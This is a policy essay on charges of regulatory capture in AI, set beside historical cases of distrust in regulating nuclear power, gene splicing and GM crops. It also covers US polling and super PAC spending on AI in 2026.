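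In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, political donations, retaliation against whistleblowers and research funding. Two people then read each article and marked every mechanism they found. The research team had collected 25 of the articles by sharing news with one another, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025.

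They found 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 of the articles. About half of the articles also contained an argument used to justify the industry's influence. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. Companies use these arguments to oppose rules, so the results, like the interviews, point mainly toward weak regulation.

The count depends heavily on which articles the team read and how it read them. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the team's own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Two people read each article, and before comparing notes they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had no mechanism in common in 35. They settled their differences through discussion, and another team might have reached different results.

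The list of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes disregarding existing laws, such as copyright, which a company can do without affecting any regulator's decisions. It also includes both playing down AI's risks and posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action, so a company's reassurances can count against it, and so can its warnings if the reader thinks it has done too little. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show whether these mechanisms changed any regulation. By Wei and colleagues' definition, most of the 249 instances are therefore possible routes to capture rather than proven cases. The count can't show that capture is an emergency, though Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat it as one.

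### The charge in American politics, 2023 to 2026

Altman's call for licenses set off the first big dispute. Critics who warned of capture in 2023 included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face; and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Licensing could have hurt all three businesses, since Meta released its models for anyone to download, Hugging Face runs a website that distributes such models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups. Wei and colleagues cite these critics when they question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. The critics may still be right, but anyone who discounts Altman's testimony because he could profit from licensing should discount their warnings too.

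Later that year, critics extended the charge from companies to philanthropists. Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had paid for fellowships that placed technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics complained that this network drew officials' attention to the risk of human extinction and away from harms AI was already causing. They also noted that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which might benefit from the licensing rules that some people in the network favored.

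The complaint raises a fair question about who pays for advice to the government, but the same question applies to the industry. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some government posts have no public funding and depend on outside money, which companies can provide. A former congressional staffer thought more technical staff made offices less likely to support the most extreme regulation, the opposite of what critics of the safety fellowships feared. Congress could address both concerns by paying for its own specialists.

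By October 2025 David Sacks, a White House official, was making the charge. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the attack, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company and that Amodei rejected the accusation.

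In at least one important case, the evidence contradicted Sacks's claim about startups. A month earlier, Anthropic had endorsed a California safety law that puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which few startups earn. His argument was stronger for state laws taken together, since dozens of different laws could burden a small company even if each were mild. But he also had his own interests as an investor, and the administration he worked for wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

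After Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Sacks repeated the charge and President Trump added a different one. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). A rule that bankrupts the leading companies can't also protect their lead, so Trump and Sacks could both be right only if they had different rules in mind, such as a strict limit that would ruin the companies and a mild one that would help them.

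Sacks also accused the companies of wanting to slow down because they could face huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. This motive is selfish but useful, because liability is meant to make companies more careful.

Other critics feared that the rules would be too weak and that the government would let the companies supervise themselves. Experts and former government evaluators said that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

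Several groups stood to gain if the slowdown failed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who sells chips to AI developers, dismissed the risks as overblown. Many American businesses save money by using open models from China, and Olson reported that a slowdown could lead to restrictions on those models. But commercial interest doesn't predict everyone's position. Microsoft's Satya Nadella has embraced open models but still indicated that he agreed with Amodei's call.

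The White House also kept its freedom to act case by case. Trump said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). In June 2026 the administration had used export-control law to ban two Anthropic models for about two weeks, because no AI safety law gave it that power. Relying on the president's judgment still leaves a risk of capture, because a company would need to win over only one office and could do so without a public hearing.

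### What the public makes of the companies' proposals

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19 for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). It weighted the results to match the population and reported a margin of error of 2.8 points. Forty-three percent thought the rules AI companies propose are primarily designed to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they are primarily meant to protect the public, 15 percent thought the two motives are equal, and 33 percent were unsure. Adults under 30 were the most suspicious, with 53 percent saying the rules are primarily designed to benefit the companies.

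The wording may have raised the 43 percent. Respondents who chose that answer also had to accept that companies benefit through rules that favor established players and block competition. Some may never have considered this before Verasight suggested it. Others may have thought that companies want weak rules, but had to choose an answer that described something else.

Suspicion of the companies' motives didn't stop people from supporting regulation. In the same survey, 89 percent supported requiring independent experts to review the most powerful systems before release, and 81 percent would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. Even if everyone who opposed independent review were among the suspicious 43 percent, about seven in ten of that group would still support it. By the same reasoning, more than half of the group would support the power to block.

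However, Verasight asked about these rules before it asked about motives, and it didn't mention that AI companies had proposed any of them. The survey therefore can't show how many supporters would change their minds after hearing that Anthropic wanted the same rule. To find out, a pollster could describe one rule to everyone and tell a random half that AI companies support it.

### Does a company's gain make a rule bad?

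Politicians who make the capture charge often move quickly from a company's motives to the quality of the rule. Written out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. The company would gain from the rule.
2. It would gain at other people's expense.
3. The company's influence is the reason for the rule, or for its present form.
4. The public would be better off without the rule.

The conclusion that the rule is bad depends on the fourth premise. The other three are reasons to suspect the fourth is true, but they can't prove it.

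The claim that safety rules benefit the leading AI companies is often plausible, though hard to check. A safety rule costs these companies money and may also lose them customers, so they gain only if it hurts their rivals more or protects them from something worse. The R Street Institute suggests that some companies want to head off harsher laws, which would be a gain even if the rule lowered their profits.

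The second premise fails when the company and the public gain from the same thing. If a testing rule prevents a cyberattack, the company avoids lawsuits and hospitals keep their computers running. The premise is stronger when complying with a rule has high fixed costs. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug regulation, where proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs so much that large, established firms can afford it far more easily than small ones.

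The third premise needs evidence of influence, and a company's public support for a rule isn't enough. Large majorities of Americans wanted safety standards for AI before the leading companies asked for a slowdown, so a legislator may have listened to the public instead. A company's influence is easier to trace in a particular exemption or threshold than in the general idea of regulating AI.

An example with invented numbers shows why the fourth premise doesn't follow from the others. Suppose a rule costs customers and small firms 35 units through compliance and weaker competition, and gives the leading company 12 units of extra profit. If the rule also prevents 50 units of harm to the public, everyone else is 15 units better off overall, but if it prevents only 30, they are 5 units worse off. The company gains 12 units in both cases, so we can't tell from its profit whether the rule is worth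 having.

Drug-testing rules show that regulation can favor large firms and still be worth having, since few people would want to go back to untested medicines. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) similarly accepts that political influence often distorts regulation, but rejects the view that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

Removing a rule can also leave the public with another captured system. The R Street Institute recommends private governance, in which insurers and independent bodies compete to set standards, and cites credit-rating agencies as a model. But before the 2008 financial crisis, those agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed, and the banks selling the investments paid for the ratings. Some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that AI auditors could become just as dependent on the companies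 they assess.

A charge of regulatory capture can help one industry while exposing another. Wei and colleagues cite Adler's study of Boston's ride-for-hire industry, where talk of regulatory capture helped legitimize deregulation. They warn that making the accusation while legislators are debating a rule can be confusing or counterproductive.

### Telling capture from a sincere warning

Officials and journalists cannot observe an executive's motives, but they can check whether a company accepts rules that would cost it money. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain danger is real. A company backs a rule that would also help its business, and the official thinks the company would back it 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 70 percent of the time if it were not. The company's support should raise the official's estimate only to 56 percent. If the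 rule would be expensive for the company, the two figures might be 40 and 5 percent, and its support should raise the estimate to 89 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why support for a costly rule is much better evidence than a speech.

Provisions that burden a company might include legal liability, inspectors it can't choose, or a government power to block its next model. It matters whether the burden is heavier for the company than for its rivals. A company that can easily afford an expensive test may welcome it because others can't.

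The details of a proposal can show whom it would burden. A company trying to shut out startups would want duties that apply to every developer, or fees that don't depend on size, while one worried mainly about the most dangerous models would accept thresholds that exempt small developers. But an exemption for small companies doesn't rule out a self-interested motive, because the rule could still hurt a large rival that releases open models and can't control what people do with them.

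Companies' private lobbying is another test of their public statements. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Trade associations deserve particular attention because, according to a congressional staffer, they generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company that calls for strict rules while paying an association to oppose them should have to explain why.

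Federal lobbying records list spending, issues and often the bills that lobbyists discussed, but companies don't have to state which side they took, and dinners and informal meetings may not appear at all. Letters and proposed amendments reveal more about a company's position. In 2024, for example, Anthropic asked California legislators to remove the state's power to sue over an AI company's safety practices before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, the company wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Neither Anthropic's critics nor its admirers would have predicted, from their usual accounts of the company, that it would weaken a safety bill and then cautiously support it.

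A company that wants officials to act on a warning should let them verify it. It can give outside researchers access to the model, publish unfavorable test results and report its own accidents. If it says a model is too dangerous to release but won't let independent experts examine it, officials have little way to tell the warning from an advertisement.

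## What distrust did to the rules for nuclear power, gene splicing and GM crops

Outsiders can check a safety claim only if they see the unfavorable test results as well as the favorable ones. In 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission tried to conceal some worrying results about nuclear reactors, and Congress abolished it three years later. Distrust of experts also changed the rules for gene splicing in the 1970s and for genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1990s. Cambridge, Massachusetts, let gene-splicing research go ahead under local supervision, while the European Union approved no new GM crops for more than five years.

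### A regulator that promoted its own industry

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage commercial nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the agency had to protect the public without imposing requirements that held back the industry. Balancing the two became harder when utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them far larger than any in operation. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent, while its regulatory staff grew by only about 50 percent.

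Larger reactors were also harder to contain in an accident. In a small plant, engineers expected the containment building to hold in the radioactive material even if the core melted. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that the building might not hold in a large plant if the emergency cooling system failed. Yet the AEC moved money from research on this problem to a new type of reactor, the fast breeder. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. About 90 percent of the water ran out through the break in the system without reaching the core.

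The tests used a model that differed from a real reactor in several ways, so they didn't prove that the cooling systems would fail. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's account of these years, utilities were pressing the AEC to license plants faster, and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. When the news came out, critics demanded a halt to licensing and the closure of the 11 plants then running. Hearings on the cooling rules lasted 135 days and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about them.

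The AEC lost support on other issues too. It refused to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers and lakes, saying it had no legal power to do so. It also opposed bills to grant it that power unless they covered coal and oil plants. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act".

Stricter rules did little to restore trust. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at a laboratory funded by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), estimated that the permitted radiation from nuclear plants would cause 17,000 extra cancer cases a year if everyone in the country received it. Most radiation specialists thought the real risk was far smaller, and most plants already released less than 3 percent of what the rules allowed. The AEC still proposed cutting the limits about a hundredfold.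 Many critics were unimpressed because they distrusted the agency itself and doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, accepted the court's ruling and told the industry in October 1971 that the agency would act as a referee and stop fighting the industry's political battles. Some environmentalists warmed to him, but the disputes continued. By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for promotion and regulation. President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC in October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a second agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

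Distrust wasn't the only reason for the change. The oil embargo of 1973 had made energy a national priority, and the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) presented the bill as a way to manage federal energy work more efficiently. This gave members of Congress who cared little about reactor safety a reason to vote for it.

### What Three Mile Island changed

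On March 28, 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The plant released little dangerous radiation, but for a time many people feared widespread contamination. A commission appointed by President Carter and led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional outlook still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress had removed the conflict of interest from the law, but the new agency had inherited the old one's regulatory staff, whose habits took longer to change.

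The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island changed regulation more than the breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission had. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to pay much more attention to operator training, emergency planning and severe accidents that start with small equipment failures. Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear power regulation. No American power reactor has had a comparable accident since. The reforms may be the reason, but serious accidents were rare before 1979 too.

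The public also wanted stricter rules. In 1976, Gallup found that 40 percent of Americans wanted nuclear plants to cut back operations until tougher safety regulations were in force. Just after the accident, 66 percent did. Opinion remained divided for decades. The Manhattan Institute's *Is There a Future for Nuclear Power in the United States?* cites a 2019 Gallup poll in which 49 percent favored nuclear power and 49 percent opposed it.

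Researchers disagree about how much the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did to stop reactor construction. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that it turned the public against nuclear energy and stopped the growth of a reactor fleet that the government had once expected to reach 1,000 plants by 2000. But the timing suggests that the industry was in trouble well before then. Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out in a blog post that utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) later calculated that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

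Utilities had planned for electricity demand to keep growing by about 7 percent a year, as it had in the 1960s, but after the oil shocks of the 1970s it grew by about 3 percent. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more. Interest rates then reached about 20 percent around 1980, which especially hurt plants that took many years to build and earned nothing until they opened. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, where no comparable accident had happened.

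The effects of distrust and cost are hard to separate completely, because lawsuits and new safety requirements delay construction, and each year of delay adds interest. Koomey and Hultman accept that the rules introduced after the accident raised the cost of some unfinished plants, and they list the industry's loss of credibility as one of five main causes of its decline. The evidence suggests that weak demand and high costs had nearly ended new orders by 1979, and that distrust then made it harder to finish the remaining plants or revive the industry.

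### Scientists who wrote their own rules

The gene-splicing controversy began when scientists warned about the risks of their own work. By the early 1970s they could join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected that it might be dangerous.

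In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiments until they understood the risks better. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have combined DNA from animal viruses with other DNA that could copy itself. Other gene-splicing work could continue. Cook-Deegan reports in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that no one is known to have violated this voluntary pause.

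About 150 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide how to resume the work. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a meeting open to the press but not to the public. Berg chose the guests, and the 16 journalists he invited agreed to publish nothing until it was over. Members of Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, said in an open letter that molecular biologists couldn't regulate the field wisely without public participation. The conference participants did not formally discuss the letter.

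On the last day, all but four or five participants backed provisional rules that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted them almost immediately for federally supported laboratories. Park and Thacher (1977) complained in *Dealing With Experts* that most members of the panel that then wrote the full NIH guidelines already used the techniques or planned to. Their article appeared in the magazine of Science for the People, but the complaint didn't depend on radical politics. Lawyers at Asilomar had also warned the scientists that the public would insist on having a say.

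### The Cambridge review board

In Cambridge, distrust centered on Harvard. In June 1976 a local weekly reported that the university planned to build a laboratory for experiments at P3, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot, called a public hearing. On June 23, the day the NIH released its guidelines, residents packed City Hall to hear scientists argue with each other.

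Two weeks later the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the two highest levels, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also created a board to study the danger to public health.

In an August 1976 letter, Cambridge city manager James Sullivan explained how he had chosen the board's members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute had arisen from disagreement among scientists, and most people who understood the subject already had an opinion. Instead he picked residents from different walks of life, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor and a nun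 who worked at a hospital.

The board's members knew more about health than a randomly chosen group would have. Two were physicians, one of them a specialist in infectious diseases. But none had experience in biology research, according to Cambridge Day. The health commissioner, who chaired the board at first, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. The board ran itself like a jury, hearing 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberating for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

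The board decided unanimously that the research could proceed under extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to make most of the board's recommendations law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required every laboratory in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, regardless of who funded the work. Laboratories also had to train their staff, test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect whether those organisms survived in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses.

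A new city committee would review each project and inspect laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. Experiments at P3 had to use organisms weakened so that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and the ordinance banned any experiments the NIH considered more hazardous.

Park and Thacher called the board's conditions significantly stricter than the NIH guidelines, while the Crimson called them only slightly stricter. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the extra laboratory precautions were modest but the city could now inspect and close a laboratory. That power gave residents some protection even if the scientists' promises proved worthless.

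The board's decision let the research continue, but with inspections and a ban on the most dangerous experiments. It didn't ask the public to trust the researchers, which helps explain why so many people accepted it. Sheldon Krimsky, a board member, wrote that the board had noticed how many of the scientists' assurances rested on assumptions and analogies instead of hard data.

The board's independence mattered too. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, prominent Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the debate, both praised its work in The Harvard Crimson. The board also kept to a question it could answer: whether the research endangered public health in Cambridge. It left open whether people should alter genes at all, which 100 hours of meetings would probably not have settled.

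A total ban looked futile to Barbara Ackerman, the councilor who guided the ordinance through. She said scientists who couldn't work in their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci, the mayor, proposed a ban anyway and lost. He then voted for the ordinance and filed an affidavit recording his opposition to it.

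The arrangement lasted. When companies wanted to use gene splicing in manufacturing, the council brought back the same board to study the issue (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). A later version of the ordinance, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), still required laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines. Local regulation evidently didn't drive the industry away, since Cambridge became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology.

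Berkeley and San Diego also tried to regulate university research, according to the National Library of Medicine. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills over a few years, but none became law, so the NIH guidelines remained the main national rules.

Researchers broke the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA at least twice. In early 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene in bacteria using carrier DNA that the NIH had approved provisionally but not yet certified. They had misunderstood the rules. They later destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, but they didn't mention the breach when they announced their success in May, and the public learned of it from a journalist in September. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules by putting recombinant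 DNA into two patients abroad. He had to resign as department chair and lost several grants.

Cambridge's ordinance may have prevented few accidents or none. Scientists soon found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. But the ordinance clearly let gene-splicing research continue while scientists studied the risks.

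### Europe's moratorium on GM crops

European distrust of GM food owed a lot to the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease". For years, British ministers assured the public that beef from cattle with BSE posed no danger to people. In March 1996 they announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new and fatal human brain disease. A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake and had left people feeling betrayed.

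The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had a conflict of interest much like the AEC's, because it was responsible for both farmers' interests and the safety of the food they produced. Later in 1996, American ships began bringing GM soybeans mixed with conventional ones to Europe. European officials said the beans were safe, but many shoppers had heard the same about beef.

British shoppers accepted some genetically modified food at first. In 1996 two supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labeled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well until the wider controversy over GM food. Shoppers could choose whether to buy the purée, but they couldn't avoid the unlabeled GM soy in hundreds of processed foods.

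*Worlds Apart?* (George Gaskell and colleagues, 1999) compared European and American surveys from the late 1990s, which suggest a large gap in trust. About nine in ten Americans said they would trust a statement about GM food from the US Department of Agriculture. When Europeans were asked which source they trusted most to tell the truth about GM crops, few chose their national authorities, and many more chose consumer or environmental groups. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a person can trust an agency without trusting it most, but it fits how the two governments behaved.

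European governments last approved a new GM crop in 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's council of ministers, enough to block an approval, which needed 62. Applications stalled, although no law imposed a moratorium.

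The EU then rebuilt its rules. It set up the European Food Safety Authority in 2002 to assess risks separately from the politicians who decide what to allow. A 2003 law required labels on food and animal feed made from GM crops, unless the GM material had got in by accident and made up no more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient. Meat, milk and eggs from animals fed on GM feed needed no label. In May 2004 the European Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn, which ended the moratorium.

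Approvals resumed, but farmers in most of Europe still grow no GM crops. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban growing GM crops without showing that the crops are unsafe, and more than half quickly used that power. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a World Trade Organization case in 2006 over delays from the moratorium, but the ruling did little to change what European farmers planted or shoppers wanted.

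In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decided in 1992 to treat most GM foods like any other food, with no special approval or label. By 2004 more than four-fifths of American soybeans were GM. American regulators were embarrassed in 2000 when a GM corn approved only for animals turned up in taco shells. Companies recalled the products, but public confidence didn't collapse as it had in Britain over BSE. Labeling became mandatory nationwide only in 2022.

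BSE can't fully explain why Europe and the United States differed over GM crops. Austria and Denmark were skeptical of genetic engineering before 1996, Europe had stronger green parties, and the first GM crops mainly benefited farmers and American seed companies. Americans also had less reason to object once much of their food contained GM ingredients.

The new European institutions seem to have earned some trust, but it didn't extend to GM food. In a 2010 survey for the European Commission, 64 percent of Europeans trusted national and European food safety agencies for information about food risks, compared with 47 percent for national governments. Yet 66 percent were worried about GM ingredients. There is little sign that the moratorium made food safer. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed hundreds of studies and found no evidence that approved GM foods were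 riskier to eat than conventional ones.

### Why distrust led to different results

Distrust came closest to producing a ban where people had little to lose by giving up the technology. European shoppers lost almost nothing by refusing GM food, since conventional food cost about the same and tasted no different. But livestock farmers would have lost a good deal without imported soybeans. Europe kept importing GM soy for animal feed throughout the moratorium, under a 1996 approval, even though the public distrusted the same officials and seed companies. The same pattern appeared when American states banned weather modification but governments pressed on with 5G.

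Opponents also needed a way to stop the technology they distrusted. Five governments could block a GM crop, and five votes on a nine-member council could halt gene-splicing research in Cambridge. American opponents of nuclear power could delay individual plants in court, but shutting down the industry would have taken an act of Congress, and many communities already relied on its electricity.

Congress could replace the AEC because the agency's main fault, that it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was easy to see and to fix in law. Opponents and the industry could both support separating the two roles without agreeing about nuclear power. Opponents hoped for a tougher regulator, while the industry hoped that a more credible one would calm the public. Neither group got all it wanted, as Three Mile Island showed.

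The Cambridge settlement depended on conditions that were mostly missing in the European dispute over GM crops. The Cambridge dispute concerned a few laboratories in one city, the experts disagreed in public, and neither side controlled the board that judged between them. The council could have banned the work, so the universities had a reason to cooperate. In Europe, 15 countries were arguing about a product that crossed borders in bulk.

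### Where AI differs

The United States has no AI equivalent of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but it has begun to combine similar roles. In 2025 the Trump administration gave the Commerce Department both the federal center that tests AI models and a program to promote American AI exports. The center can't license or ban a model, so the conflict of interest is less serious than the AEC's, but it would grow if Congress gave the department power over model releases. Separating the roles before then would be easier than splitting an agency that had already lost the public's trust, although the early years of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggest that officials would also need some distance from the industry.

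A voluntary pause would be harder to keep today. The biologists of 1974 worked mostly at universities, relied on public grants and gave up only certain experiments for several months. AI companies have investors, pay for their own research and compete for customers. They may be more like the insulin researchers of 1977, who were racing to be first and kept quiet about their mistake.

A city also has less control over AI than Cambridge had over gene splicing. Cambridge officials could shut down a laboratory. A city can refuse to let a company build a data center, but residents could still use the company's models over the internet, and the company could train the next one elsewhere. A local board could therefore settle disputes about a data center's noise, water and electricity use, but not about whether a model is safe.

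Most countries could not do without AI as easily as Europe did without GM corn. Hundreds of millions of people have chosen to use AI, and many would notice if it disappeared. Demand for AI is still growing, whereas American utilities stopped ordering reactors when demand for electricity slowed. Distrust alone is therefore less likely to halt AI development than a comparison with nuclear power might suggest.

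New evidence also made gene splicing look safer within a few years, so regulators could start with strict rules and relax them. With AI, incidents such as the agents' attacks in 2026 have given people new reasons to worry as the models improve. The rules set by an early compromise on AI might have to become stricter, and companies that accepted the original rules could resist the changes.

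## How distrust reaches elections and legislatures

AI companies that want to resist stricter rules start with an advantage, because few Americans choose a member of Congress for his or her position on AI. In December 2025, Fox News found that 80 percent of voters favored a careful approach to developing AI. It is one of dozens of polls listed in Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). Yet in late October 2026 the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

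### How a majority of 80 percent can lose

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained why managers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan usually got the corporate takeover rules they wanted. These rules help decide who controls a country's largest companies, but they are technical and most voters ignore them. Managers had skilled lobbyists, and legislators and journalists deferred to the managers' expertise.

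Both advantages shrink when voters care more about an issue. A politician can then gain votes by opposing business, and reporters have a reason to look for other experts. Executive pay, for example, angers voters in a way that takeover law doesn't. Companies can still win a dispute that the public follows, but they have to persuade the public as well as a committee.

Companies also find it easier to organize than scattered voters do, as Mancur Olson argued, and this can defeat a popular law. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a congressional district, 80,000 of them favor mandatory safety tests, and 1 percent of those supporters would change their vote over the issue. A representative who opposes the tests loses 800 votes. If one who supports the tests would lose 1,500 votes because the industry would run advertisements in response, opposing them is safer. Supporting the tests becomes safer once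 about 1.9 percent of the tests' supporters would change their vote over the issue, even if no one's opinion of the tests has changed.

Distrust of government can discourage legislators from regulating AI. Because most Americans doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, many people who want rules will distrust any bill that would create them. A legislator who spends a year negotiating such a bill may get little credit from voters and still lose the industry's support.

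### Where AI ranked among voters' concerns

In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Ninety-three percent chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6 percent chose AI or data centers. If the members of Congress they worked for agreed, most of those members saw little electoral risk in doing nothing about AI.

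Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen more in importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

By October, 35 percent of adults named AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to an AP-NORC survey described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Eighty-five percent named the economy, 69 percent health care and 64 percent the war with Iran. In a Gallup survey that month, 30 percent of registered voters called data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress.

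These surveys used different questions, so they can't show how fast AI's importance grew between April and October. People in the AP-NORC survey could also name many issues, and someone who calls AI important may still vote on the cost of living. But AI doesn't have to be voters' top issue to change a result. In the invented district, fewer than one supporter in 50 had to care enough about AI to switch.

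Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. Data centers got more attention. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) lists them among the most discussed topics, along with Trump, affordability and corruption. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor quoted by EconoTimes, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". Testing frontier models remained closer to quiet politics, because voters don't see the tests near their homes or pay for them through their electricity bills.

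### The two networks of AI money

Much of the industry's election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave the same amount. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that by April, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million.

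Its main opponent is Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't disclose its donors. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Both networks have separate arms for Democratic and Republican candidates. Both also accept some rules, such as protections for children, but they disagree most about whether federal law should override state law.

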